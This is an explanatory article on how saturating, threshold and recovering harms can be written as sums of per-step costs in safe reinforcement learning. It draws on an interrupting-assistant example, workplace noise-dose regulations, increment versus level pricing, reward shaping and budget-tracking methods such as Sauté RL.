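# Representing saturating, threshold and recovering harms as sums of per-step costs

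## Per-step costs and harms that depend on the past

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of numerical rewards. Designers who want the agent to avoid harm usually assign its actions a second number, a cost, and add up the costs over time. This works for a delivery robot that scratches door frames, because ten scratches cost ten times as much to repair as one. It works less well when the damage from an action depends on what came before it. The tenth notification in an hour does not annoy a person exactly as much as the first, and a night's sleep undoes much of a day's fatigue. How much of the past the model keeps determines whether a sum of costs can still give the right total for such harms and, if it cannot, what the designer must add to the model.

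### The decision problem and its budget

The usual mathematical description of the agent's task is a *Markov decision process*. Take an assistant program on an office worker's computer that, every ten minutes, either interrupts the worker with a message or stays silent. The *state* is whatever the model records about the present, such as whether the worker is in a meeting and how many messages are waiting. The *action* is to interrupt or not. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action: a meeting may end, or a new message may arrive. The *reward* is a number for the step, here the value of a message delivered in time. The *discount factor*, written γ and at most 1, is the number by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward or cost. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected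 value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. With γ = 0.99, a reward 48 steps away, which for this assistant is one eight-hour day, counts for about 62 percent of its face value.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Rewards and costs are restricted in the same way, so a *per-step cost* is a number assigned to one time step based only on the state and action at that step. If the assistant's state doesn't record earlier interruptions, a per-step cost can't increase with the number of interruptions.

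In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected sum of costs within a budget. The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a unit of harm is worth, as they would if they subtracted costs from rewards. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. For the assistant, a designer might count each interruption as four minutes of lost work and set a budget of eight minutes a day, which allows two interruptions on average.

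A budget on the average cost still allows the cost to be concentrated in a short period. An assistant that stays silent for two days and interrupts six times on the third accumulates 24 minutes in three days, which meets the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy such a budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It adds a second limit, on the cost of each action, which the system recomputes from the remaining budget and the number of steps left. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also tracks the remaining budget. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives an industrial example, a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. A budget on overheating limits the average over many runs but doesn't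 rule out any particular violation.

The budget also counts six interruptions in one day as exactly the same harm as two a day for three days. This assumption about office workers may be false.

### A test for additive harm

Let the *exposure* xₜ be the amount of potentially harmful treatment delivered at step t, with 1 for an interruption and 0 for silence. Let H(x₁, …, x_T) be the total harm of a history of T steps. The harm is *additive* when H equals the sum of per-step costs, c₁(x₁) + … + c_T(x_T).

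A harm is additive if and only if the extra harm from an exposure at any step does not depend on the exposures at other steps. This extra harm is the difference between the total harm with the exposure and without it, when every other step is unchanged. If the total is a sum of per-step costs, the costs of the other steps cancel in this difference, leaving only a fixed amount for that step. Conversely, suppose each exposure adds a fixed amount of harm regardless of which others are present. A history with no exposures has zero harm, so adding the exposures one at a time gives a total equal to the sum of their fixed amounts, and each amount can serve as the cost of its step.

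A harm fails the test only if exposures at different times interact. An interruption during a meeting may cost three times as much as one at a quiet desk, provided that the assistant's earlier interruptions don't affect who is in a meeting. The cost can also rise arbitrarily steeply with the size of the exposure within a step, so that a siren costs a thousand times as much as a chime. A harm that fails the test may still be representable if past exposures change the state, because per-step costs can then depend on those exposures through the state. For instance, the cost at each step can be the rise in harm since the step before.

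### Two interruptions

The table compares common shapes of harm using small numbers. Suppose past interruptions leave a *harm level* h, which summarises how much harm they have done so far. At the end of two steps, a *harm curve* F converts h into a cost in minutes of lost work. In the first four rows, h is the number of interruptions. In the last two, h also halves between step 1 and step 2.

| Shape of the harm | Harm curve F(h) | Step 1 only | Step 2 only | Both steps | Sum of the two single harms |
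|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4h | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Saturating | 8(1 − 2^(−h)) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Accelerating | 4h² | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Threshold | 0 below h = 2, then 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recovering, straight curve | 4h | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Recovering, accelerating curve | 4h² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

A *saturating harm* is one in which each further exposure adds less than the one before. A sum of fixed per-step costs overstates this harm and makes the agent too timid. Suppose each message is worth 3.5 minutes to the worker. An agent penalized four minutes per interruption never interrupts, even though two interruptions would gain the worker 7 minutes and lose them only 6. A single interruption would be a net loss, so the best policy is to interrupt twice or not at all, which no fixed penalty per interruption can express.

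With an accelerating harm, the error runs the other way, and the per-step charge understates the total harm. If a message is worth five minutes and each interruption is charged at four, the agent counts a gain of one minute each time and interrupts at both steps. The real harm of two interruptions is 16 minutes, so the true result is 10 − 16 = −6, whereas a single interruption would have left the worker one minute better off. Raising the charge to eight minutes would make the total for two interruptions correct, but the charge for one would be double the real harm, and the agent would send no messages. A fixed charge can be right for only one pattern of use.

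*Threshold harm*, which is small until a level is crossed and large afterwards, is the hardest to detect by experiment. In the table, each interruption alone is harmless, but the two together result in ten lost minutes. If the threshold were three interruptions, an experimenter who tested only up to two would see no harm and wrongly conclude that the harm was additive. A harm is additive only if it passes the test for every combination of other exposures, including long combinations that nobody has tried.

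*Recovering harm*, whose level falls during periods without exposure, passes the test when the curve is straight and the level fades in proportion to its size. The early interruption contributes two minutes instead of four because half of it has worn off, but it contributes those two minutes whether or not another interruption follows. A cost that depends on the time of the exposure can represent this. Recovery is harder to represent when the curve is bent. With the accelerating curve and no recovery, two interruptions do 8 minutes more harm than the sum of their separate harms. If the level halves once between them, the excess falls to 4 minutes, as in the last row, and if it halves twice, the excess falls to 2. The model therefore has to include how long ago the earlier interruption was, as well as whether there was one.

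Recovery at a fixed rate is different again, because it makes the harm non-additive even when the curve is straight. Suppose the level drops by half a unit after each step, never below zero. After both steps and their rests, an interruption at step 1 alone has left no harm, one at step 2 alone has left 2 minutes, and the pair has left 4. The pair leaves more than the sum of the two because the rest after step 2 removes at most half a unit, whether one interruption or two came before it.

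The budget treats the assistant that saves its six interruptions for every third day the same as one that interrupts twice a day, whichever curve applies. If the count of interruptions restarts every morning, the two schedules both lose 24 minutes over three days with the straight curve. With the accelerating curve, bunching the interruptions loses 144 minutes and spreading them out loses 48. With the saturating curve, bunching does less harm, losing just under 8 minutes compared with 18.

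### The noise dose

Regulators of workplace noise have used an additive rule for decades, and have argued for almost as long about whether hearing damage adds up in the way the rule implies. The US limit is in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. A worker may spend 8 hours a day at 90 dBA, a decibel scale weighted to match the sensitivity of the ear. Every 5 dB more halves the time, to 4 hours at 95 dBA and 2 hours at 100 dBA. For a day with several noise levels the rule is a sum,

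C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ,

where C is the time the worker spends at a level and T is the time allowed at that level. The day is over the limit if the sum exceeds 1, or 100 percent.

In the terms used above, an hour at a given level has a per-step cost of 1/T, and the day has a budget of 1. The budget applies to each worker's actual day, so a quiet Monday does not increase Tuesday's budget. The federal rule also has something like the second limit on single actions, because its table of permissible levels stops at 115 dBA, which is allowed for a quarter of an hour or less.

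The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency that recommends standards to OSHA, uses the same sum with different allowed times. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) starts from 85 dBA for 8 hours and halves the time for every 3 dB, so that at level L the allowed time in minutes is

T = 480 / 2^((L − 85)/3).

At 100 dBA, the federal OSHA rule allows 2 hours of exposure, which is 8 hours halved twice. The NIOSH formula gives 15 minutes, which is 8 hours halved five times. Two hours at 100 dBA is therefore a full daily dose under the OSHA rule and eight daily doses under the NIOSH formula.

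| Sound level | OSHA: time allowed | NIOSH: time allowed | OSHA time as a multiple of NIOSH time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dBA | 8 h | 2 h 31 min | 3.2 |
| 95 dBA | 4 h | 47 min 37 s | 5 |
| 100 dBA | 2 h | 15 min | 8 |
| 105 dBA | 1 h | 4 min 43 s | 13 |
| 115 dBA | 15 min | 28 s | 32 |

If a worker spends three hours at 90 dBA, one hour at 100 dBA, and the rest of the shift below 80 dBA, the noise dose under the federal rule is 3/8 + 1/2, or 87.5 percent, and the day is legal. Using NIOSH's allowed times, the dose for the same day is about 519 percent.

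The lower starting point accounts for part of the gap. NIOSH estimates that 40 years of work at 85 dBA causes hearing impairment in 8 percent of workers, compared with 25 percent at 90 dBA. The rest of the gap comes from the exchange rate, the increase in decibels that halves the allowed time. According to *Occupational Noise*, some studies found that using a 3 dB exchange rate in OSHA's rules would identify 1.5 to 3 times as many workers as potentially at risk.

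An increase of 3 dB doubles the energy of a sound. The 3 dB rule thus expresses the equal-energy hypothesis, that equal amounts of sound energy do equal damage however they are spread over time. The hypothesis is a biological claim that the damage is additive, with energy as the per-step cost. Some of the evidence comes from animals. Suter (1992), in *The Relationship of the Exchange Rate to Noise-Induced Hearing Loss*, a review for NIOSH, reports an experiment by Ward and Nelson in which 4 hours at 114 dB, 2 hours at 117, 1 hour at 120 and half an hour at 123 caused roughly the same permanent loss at high frequencies.

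### An allowance for rest

A 5 dB increase multiplies sound energy by about 3.2, but the federal rule only doubles the noise dose. OSHA explains why in its technical manual. The agency knew that energy doubles every 3 dB, but thought it important to account for the time workers spend away from the noise during the workday, and considered the 5 dB rate sufficient for this. Time away matters because loud noise can cause a recovering harm. It temporarily raises the quietest level a person can hear, and hearing returns to normal within hours or days if the noise stops. A worker who gets breaks from the noise should therefore suffer less harm than the total sound energy suggests.

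The exchange rate is the wrong place to allow for breaks, though, as the test for additive harm shows. Suppose one worker spends two unbroken hours at 100 dBA and another spends eight separate quarter-hours at 100 dBA, each followed by 45 minutes of quiet. Both have a federal dose of 100 percent. Their doses would also be equal at 3 dB, 4 dB or any other exchange rate, because the rate only sets how much a minute at each level adds to the dose, and both workers spend the same number of minutes at 100 dBA. If rest helps, their injuries differ, and no exchange rate can reproduce the difference. The 5 dB rate applies the allowance for breaks to everyone, including people who take none.

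NIOSH's main objection is that the 5 dB rule treats continuous and interrupted noise alike, and so permits comparatively long stretches of continuous noise at high levels. NIOSH had itself recommended the 5 dB rule in 1972, based on limited data. By 1998 it held that breaks in industrial noise are too unevenly spaced, and the "quiet" between bursts too loud, for much recovery. It concluded that the 3 dB rule may be somewhat too strict for truly intermittent noise, but that the 5 dB rule protects too little in almost all other cases. W. D. Ward, whose experiments supplied much of the evidence that breaks help, also rejected the 5 dB rule, calling it a compromise that was "futile and perhaps even dangerous" because it allows single exposures at excessive levels.

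The mistake arose through a series of simplifications, each of which dropped some information about timing but kept the leniency that this information had justified. According to Suter, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and National Research Council published criteria in the mid-1960s that depended on the pattern of exposure. For intermittent noise, users calculated the share of each cycle that the noise was on, then read the allowed level from a chart. The charts proved too complicated for general use. A simplified version in 1967 assumed evenly spaced breaks, and another committee that year reduced a related set of curves to the 5 dB rule of thumb. A federal standard issued early in 1969 still had a large table of exposure indices for non-continuous noise, but the government soon withdrew it, and the version that replaced it later that year kept only the 5 dB rate.

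*Animal-to-Human Translation Difficulties and Problems With Proposed Coding-in-Noise Deficits in Noise-Induced Synaptopathy* describes mice that spent 168 hours at 84 dB without significant loss of the connections between ear and nerve, although 2 hours at 100 dB, about half as much energy, destroyed many of them. This counts against energy as the measure of harm, but it doesn't settle whether the harm is additive, because a sum with a per-step cost near zero at 84 dB would fit the results as well as a theory of continuous repair would. The informative comparison keeps the level and total time fixed and changes only the spacing. *The chinchilla animal model for hearing science and noise-induced hearing loss* states that on this comparison, intermittent noise causes less hearing loss than continuous noise in both humans and animals.

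The size of the effect depends on the pattern of noise and quiet. In an experiment by Ward and Turner that Suter summarises, noise in 30-second bursts that was on half the time killed fewer of the ear's sensory cells than the same energy without breaks. The reduction in damage was equivalent to turning the noise down by 2 dB, which removes a little over a third of the energy. For ten-minute bursts spread thinly over eleven weeks, the equivalent reduction was 6 to 7 dB. Among factory workers, however, Suter found that hearing losses from varying noise agreed fairly well with predictions from continuous noise. Some studies found less damage than the total energy predicts in workplaces with real quiet between bursts, such as forests, but the findings conflict. A sum can be nearly right in a factory because the ear seldom has a chance to recover there, so it may not be right elsewhere.

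The sum can also be too low when exposures interact. NIOSH reviews several studies in which hammering or other impacts on top of steady noise did more harm than the two would have done separately, but in animals this excess disappeared at levels common in industry.

The daily dose also assumes that the ear recovers overnight, because it resets to zero every morning. OSHA itself warns that shifts longer than eight hours leave the ears less time to recover before the next shift, so temporary hearing losses can become permanent sooner. One volunteer in research that Suter reviews needed four to seven days to recover from 19.5 hours of noise at 92.5 dB. Anyone who went back to work the next day in that condition would start with a dose of zero even though their hearing had not recovered.

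Ward saw no simple way to correct the 3 dB rule for breaks, because the correction would depend on the length of the bursts and the share of time the noise is on. Suter adds that it also depends on the sound level during the pauses. A noise meter that keeps only a running total records none of these. It might need all of them, or only one number, such as the current shift in the worker's hearing, if that number predicted future damage as well as the full record did. Models of batteries, muscles, lakes and people tired of reminders also need enough information about the past for a sum of per-step costs to be correct, but the information needed differs from case to case.

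## How a harm level turns history-dependent harm into a sum

Some lasting harms can be written as a sum of per-step costs without any record of the past. Suppose each interruption distracts the office worker for the next hour or so, and this distraction adds to that from other interruptions and fades on the same schedule whatever else happens. The designer can then assign the cost of the whole hour to the step at which the assistant interrupts. For most other history-dependent harms, the designer has to store a harm level in the agent's state and update it at every step. The harm can then be written as a sum of per-step costs, but the designer can compute those costs from the level in more than one way, and the choice determines whether harm that heals adds to the total.

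### Charging the whole harm at once

Number the steps from 0, and let wₖ be the share of an exposure's effect that remains k steps later, with w₀ = 1. The harm level just after step t adds up what remains of every exposure so far:

hₜ₊₁ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + …

Suppose also that the harm curve is straight, so that the worker loses a·hₜ₊₁ minutes during step t, for some fixed number a. An exposure xₜ then costs the worker a·w₀·xₜ minutes at step t, a·w₁·xₜ at the next step, and so on. Discounted back to step t, these losses come to

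a·xₜ·(w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …) = a·W·xₜ,

where W stands for the sum in brackets. None of the terms is negative, so adding up the losses exposure by exposure gives the same total as adding them up step by step. A per-step cost of aWx therefore gives the right discounted total for every possible schedule of interruptions, although it depends only on the present exposure.

The fading can follow any pattern for which W is finite. The distraction could even peak twenty minutes after the interruption. The simplest case is exponential fading, in which a fraction ρ of the level survives each step. Then wₖ = ρᵏ, the sum is a geometric series, and the charge per unit of a is

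x / (1 − γρ).

With γ = 0.99 and a harm level that halves every step, W is 1.98, so an interruption that loses four minutes in its own step carries a total charge of 7.92 minutes. If 90 percent of the level survives each step, W rises to about 9.2. Without discounting, the total over an endless run is infinite for a harm that never fades and for some harms that fade as a power of the elapsed time. If the run ends after a known number of steps, the sum in W stops there, and the charge shrinks as the end approaches.

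Other work on delayed costs relies on the same rearrangement. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, convert problems with delays into problems without them, reasoning that the agent can incur a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, provided the discounting is right. *RUDDER* (2018) describes a learning method that aims to eliminate delayed rewards by moving them to other steps, without changing any policy's expected total. Counting harm in advance has the same advantage, because the agent incurs the full cost of an interruption immediately and doesn't have to work out which of the last dozen actions caused the present distraction.

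The advance charge fails when the curve is bent or has a threshold, because no fixed charge per interruption is then correct. It also fails when exposures or later actions change how the level fades. This happens, for example, when the level falls at a fixed rate until it reaches zero, or when the assistant can speed up recovery by silencing the worker's phone for an hour. An assistant that has already been charged in full for its interruptions gains nothing by providing the quiet hour. Random fading is less of a problem, because the designer can replace wₖ with the expected share as long as the agent can't influence it.

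A harm level can also change what people do. An annoyed worker may stop reading messages, which makes the next message worth less. The advance charge may still account correctly for the annoyance itself, but the agent needs the level in its state to predict whether its messages will be read, and therefore what rewards it will get. This is true even though the harm is linear in the level.

### Storing the level

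*State augmentation* means adding variables to the agent's state so that costs and transitions depend only on the present. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) applies this to rewards that depend on history. In one example, an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. A state that records only the coffee's location doesn't include the request. The paper's algorithm attaches a logical formula about the past to each state, so that the state and formula together determine the reward. The best policy for the enlarged problem is then also the best policy for the original one.

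Much of the work by Bacchus and colleagues is about keeping only the history that affects the reward. If a reward depends on whether the agent has ever reached a goal, one yes-or-no entry is enough, whereas a complete log of the agent's states would grow without limit.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a construction for numerical totals. They start from a task in which the agent's score is some function of all its rewards, such as the smallest reward or the average, instead of their sum. Applied to harm, with exposures in place of rewards, the construction has the designer store a level h next to the ordinary state and update it after each exposure by a fixed rule, hₜ₊₁ = u(hₜ, xₜ). At each step the agent then pays the change in harm,

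F(hₜ₊₁) − F(hₜ).

This is *increment pricing*. Over T steps the charges add up to

[F(h₁) − F(h₀)] + [F(h₂) − F(h₁)] + … + [F(h_T) − F(h_{T−1})] = F(h_T) − F(h₀).

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the final harm minus the starting harm. If the starting harm is zero, the sum equals the harm of the agent's whole history.

Nägele and colleagues prove that this also holds on average when events are random. For any policy that acts on the ordinary state and h, the expected sum of the increments equals the expected value of the original, non-additive score. The proof matches each history of the original task with a history of the enlarged one. Because h discards detail, several original histories may match the same enlarged history, but they all have the same score, and their probabilities add up to its probability. Since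 the equality holds for every policy, any standard learning algorithm can work on the enlarged task and keep any guarantees it had. The agent must keep tracking h after training because its policy takes h as an input.

A suitable h always exists, because the designer can store every exposure so far, but this record grows with each step. h can keep a constant size if and only if the designer can calculate the harm from a fixed-length list of numbers that a single rule updates using their previous values and the latest exposure. Nägele and colleagues warn that this condition may be hard to check for a given score. They offer a sufficient condition that is easier to check: the score depends only on the number of steps and on k running results, each of which combines one new term at a time by an operation such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger value. Then h needs at most k + 1 numbers.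 An average needs a total and a count, and a maximum needs only the highest value so far.

Most of the harms in the two-interruption example can be tracked with one or two numbers. A count of interruptions takes one number. A level that halves each step also takes one, with the rule hₜ₊₁ = hₜ/2 + xₜ, as does a level that recovers by half a unit per step, with the rule hₜ₊₁ = max(hₜ + xₜ − ½, 0). A harm with a fast-fading part and a slow-fading part takes two. By contrast, tracking the number of interruptions in the past eight hours takes about 48 yes-or-no entries, because the designer has to know when each old interruption drops out of the window. This can multiply the number of states by 2⁴⁸, so the choice of level also affects how much computation is needed.

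h is a *sufficient statistic* for future harm when it predicts that harm as well as the full history does. The theorem assumes the harm function, so it can't show that a real worker's annoyance halves every ten minutes.

### Evidence from small experiments

Nägele and colleagues use a two-step task to show why h is needed. In the first step, the agent has no choice and receives 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, it can take a safe action that always gives 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with 90 percent probability and −2 otherwise. The score is the lower of the two rewards.

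After a first reward of 1, the safe action always lowers the score to 0, while the gamble gives an average score of 0.7. After a first reward of −1, neither action can raise the score, and the gamble might lower it further. The agent should therefore gamble after 1 and play safe after −1, for an expected score of −0.15. This requires remembering the first reward, which is what h contains.

An earlier method by Cui and Yu, which doesn't store that reward, always plays safe and scores −0.5. An agent that always gambles also needs no memory, and its expected score is −0.2, so remembering the first reward adds only 0.05 in this task. The other 0.3 of the gap comes from a weakness in Cui and Yu's method, which is guaranteed to find the best policy only when nothing is random.

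A larger test used Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft in gusty wind. The researchers wanted a safe landing with a low top speed, since a real craft might overheat at high speed. For one group of agents, the state included the highest speed so far, and an agent was penalized only when it exceeded that speed. Another group was penalized at every step in proportion to the square of the speed. The researchers varied the weight of the penalty and trained five agents for each setting. The agents penalized for peak speed consistently found a better trade-off between landing reward and top speed. This shows that the construction works with an ordinary learning algorithm. It is weaker evidence against additive penalties in general, because a higher power of speed would penalize the peak more selectively than the square does.

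In a third experiment, agents traded shares and tried to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by its standard deviation. Agents trained on the exact ratio averaged 13.3 in the training years, compared with 10.5 for agents trained on an additive approximation. In later years outside the training data, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, with no significant difference. A designer who replaces a rough additive cost with an exact formula for fatigue or annoyance could likewise get a closer fit to the training data but no improvement in use, if those data don't resemble the people who will use the system.

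### Four interruptions, charged two ways

The alternative to increment pricing is *level pricing*, in which the agent incurs a cost of F(h) at every step while the harm is present. This is also a per-step cost once the state includes h. Under level pricing, F(h) is the number of minutes the worker loses in each ten-minute step, whereas under increment pricing it is a loss the worker bears once, like a repair bill.

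The table shows four interruptions in a row, then two steps of silence. For the saturating and threshold harms, the level h counts the interruptions and never falls. The saturating harm has the curve 8(1 − 2^(−h)), and the threshold harm is 0 when h is below 3 and 10 otherwise. The recovering harm has the linear curve 4h, and its level halves before each new step.

| Step | Saturating: F(h) | Change | Threshold: F(h) | Change | Recovering: F(h) | Change |
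|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st interruption | 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| 2nd interruption | 6 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +2 |
| 3rd interruption | 7 | +1 | 10 | +10 | 7 | +1 |
| 4th interruption | 7.5 | +0.5 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 1st silence | 7.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.75 | −3.75 |
| 2nd silence | 7.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.875 | −1.875 |
| Total charge | 39.5 | 7.5 | 40 | 10 | 30.125 | 1.875 |

The F(h) columns give the charges under level pricing, and the "Change" columns give them under increment pricing. The saturating and recovering harms have identical numbers during the interruptions and differ only in the silent steps, so an experimenter who never paused couldn't tell them apart. In both cases the level approaches a ceiling, either because the worker has stopped caring or because recovery keeps pace with new exposure.

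For the saturating harm, both rules assign the largest cost to the first interruption and the smallest to the fourth. When there is also recovery, such a curve can favour *pulsing*, which alternates bursts of exposure with rest. For the threshold harm, the entire increment falls on the third interruption. An agent that can observe h knows when the next interruption will incur that cost, whereas an agent without h would find the same action harmless twice and then very harmful the third time. Costs that are nearly always zero may also slow learning. Nägele and colleagues saw a slow start in optimisation tasks with many hundreds of steps, and suspected that the agent was receiving zero reward for almost the whole run.

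The choice of rule matters most for the recovering harm. If the silence continues, the total under level pricing rises to 32 minutes, which is four times the 8-minute advance charge for a harm that halves each step when there is no discounting. The total under increment pricing falls to zero, because this rule charged the agent 7.5 minutes while the level rose and credited the same amount as the level fell.

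Under increment pricing without discounting, the sum telescopes and the agent's total cost is just the final harm level. Harm that has healed by the end therefore costs nothing, however long it lasted. Suppose each message in the assistant's 48-step day is worth 1.5 minutes. An interruption in the last step leaves 4 minutes of harm at the end of the day, one in the step before leaves 2, and one in the step before that leaves 1. The agent should then interrupt at every step except the last two, and the worker would lose close to 8 of every 10 minutes for most of the day. Under level pricing the agent would send nothing, because even an interruption in the final step costs at least 4 minutes.

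Penalizing only the final harm level makes sense when nothing else matters, as might be the case for the condition of a rented machine on its return. People suffer pain, fear or lost concentration for as long as it lasts, so the natural choice for these harms is to penalize the level at each step. A designer could also penalize rises in the level and ignore falls. Harm that later healed would then still count, but holding the level steady would add no penalty. An agent that interrupted the worker at every step would keep the worker near the maximum level and, after the first few interruptions, incur almost no further penalty.

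### What discounting does to increments

Nägele and colleagues prove their theorem for runs of finite length without discounting and call the extension to discounting straightforward. For harm, it changes what the agent pays for. Let L be the discounted total under level pricing over an endless run, with a bounded harm curve:

L = F(h₁) + γF(h₂) + γ²F(h₃) + …

The discounted increments are

[F(h₁) − F(h₀)] + γ[F(h₂) − F(h₁)] + γ²[F(h₃) − F(h₂)] + …

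The positive terms add up to L, and the negative ones add up to F(h₀) + γL. The total is therefore

(1 − γ)L − F(h₀).

Since F(h₀) is the same for every policy from a given starting point, discounted increment pricing is level pricing multiplied by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the agent gives harm one hundredth of the weight it would under level pricing.

Under discounted increments, the agent incurs a cost when the level rises and receives a credit when it falls, but the credit is discounted more because it comes later. The net cost is the difference due to this delay, which is small for brief harms. An interruption whose effect halves each step costs 7.92 minutes under discounted level pricing and 0.079 minutes, or about five seconds, under discounted increments. If 99.9 percent of the level survived each step, the net cost under discounted increments would be about 91 percent of the initial 4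 minutes, and if the harm were permanent, it would be the full 4 minutes. Discounted increments therefore assign nearly the full initial cost to harms that outlast the agent's planning horizon, which is roughly 100 steps at this discount factor, and very little to harms that heal well within it.

To penalize the harm level at each step, the designer can use F(h) directly as the per-step cost or divide the increments by 1 − γ. To penalize only the final level, the designer must leave the harm undiscounted, even if the rewards are discounted.

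Theories of hunger and thirst use the same arithmetic. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes an animal with an ideal internal state and a "drive" that grows with its distance from that state. The animal's reward is the old drive minus the new one, which is increment pricing with the sign reversed. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The identity above shows that, with discounting, an animal that maximises its rewards also minimises its discounted drive over time. Without discounting, only the final drive would count, so a week of hunger would not lower its total reward as long as it ended with a meal.

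### A charge that cancels itself

A designer who knows reinforcement learning might write the increment slightly differently, as

γF(hₜ₊₁) − F(hₜ).

This is the standard form of *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Over T steps the discounted sum is

γᵀF(h_T) − F(h₀).

If F is bounded and the run never ends, the first part shrinks to zero and leaves only −F(h₀), so the objective doesn't depend on the harm the agent causes.

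For a threshold harm of 10 minutes that never heals, the agent's cost is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 minutes at the step when it crosses the threshold and 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 minutes at every later step. The discounted sum of these negative costs is −9.9 minutes, so they cancel the initial cost even though the worker never recovers.

For reward shaping, the cancellation is the whole point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can add the discounted difference of any function of the state without changing which policies are best. They also showed that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. The safety of this form as a hint is what makes it useless as a penalty. The plain increment escapes only because it contains something extra:

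F(hₜ₊₁) − F(hₜ) = [γF(hₜ₊₁) − F(hₜ)] + (1 − γ)F(hₜ₊₁).

The bracket has no effect on the best policy, and the remaining term is the level price multiplied by 1 − γ.

The mistake could be hard to notice early in training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a result by Wiewiora for simple agents that keep a table of the value of each action. If such an agent chooses actions by comparing those values, giving it a shaping reward has the same effect on its behavior as changing the table's starting values. A shaping penalty for harm therefore only makes the agent reluctant at the start to enter harmful states. A new agent may look cautious at first, then lose its caution as experience replaces the starting values.

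In a finite run, some of the harm remains in the sum as a leftover term, γᵀF(h_T) in this notation. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that this term depends on where the run ends and can change the best policy. For the assistant's 48-step day, it is 62 percent of the harm present at closing time. For a single run of ten such days, it is less than 1 percent. Reward shaping usually removes the term by setting F to zero in every final state, but then none of the harm is left in the sum.

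Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a reward that looks almost the same but doesn't cancel. They want to optimise a curved function of the whole discounted total, and they add a running total, called the stock, to the state. After each step they divide the stock by γ, so with γ = 0.99 it grows by about 1 percent per step even if nothing else happens. This growth offsets the discounting, so the leftover term no longer fades.

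The method works only for curves with a particular scaling property. When F(0) = 0, multiplying the stock by γ must multiply F by the same constant at every level. Without discounting, every curve has this property, and the reward becomes the plain increment. With discounting, the saturating and threshold curves in the table don't have it. The property does hold for a charge proportional to the amount by which the discounted total exceeds a fixed budget, if the stock starts at minus the budget.

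## Safety budgets in reinforcement learning and the price of extra state

The simplest harm level is the part of a fixed budget that the agent has not yet spent. The assistant has a budget of eight minutes a day and each interruption uses four, so the level starts the day at 8, falls to 4 after one interruption and to 0 after a second. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that this number is a sufficient statistic when damage comes in whole units. Methods from 2022 to 2024 store either this number or the amount already spent, and differ mainly in the penalty they apply when the budget runs out. A method from September 2026 also stores the running total, but applies a milder penalty that suits tasks with no end.

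### Sauté RL step by step

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn a task with a budget into an ordinary task without one. The designer adds a variable z to the state and sets it to the full budget d at the start. After each action with safety cost l, the new value is

z′ = (z − l)/γ.

Dividing by γ offsets the discounting, as in the method of Ávila Pires and colleagues. With γ = 0.99, a day of 48 steps without interruptions raises z from 8 to about 13 minutes, enough for three interruptions instead of two. This growth is unrelated to the worker's recovery. Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount factor to 1 in their experiments, so z only counted down.

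The designer then changes the task cost. While z is zero or more, each step has its ordinary task cost. Once z is below zero, the task cost is a large number n instead. Safety costs are never negative, so z can't rise back to zero, and the task cost stays at n for every remaining step. In the terms used above, this is level pricing with a threshold curve.

In theory n should be infinite, so that a policy with a finite total cost never exceeds the budget. For any finite n, the best policy depends only on the ordinary state and z, and its expected cost approaches that of the infinite case as n grows. In a simulation of balancing a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again slightly. The researchers attributed this to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs were between 0 and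 1.

### Acting without knowing what is left

*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives a small example of why the agent needs this number. There are two states, a run lasts ten steps, and the budget is 5. The agent does best to spend five steps in the costly state and then leave. If it knows only which state it is in, it can't tell its fifth step there from its first, so it has to guess when the budget runs out.

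If the agent can move freely between the two states, it could choose the costly one with probability one half at every step. It would spend five steps there on average, which meets a budget on the expected cost, but six or more in about 38 percent of runs. An agent with no memory would have to leave at once to be certain of staying within the budget, and would give up most of the reward.

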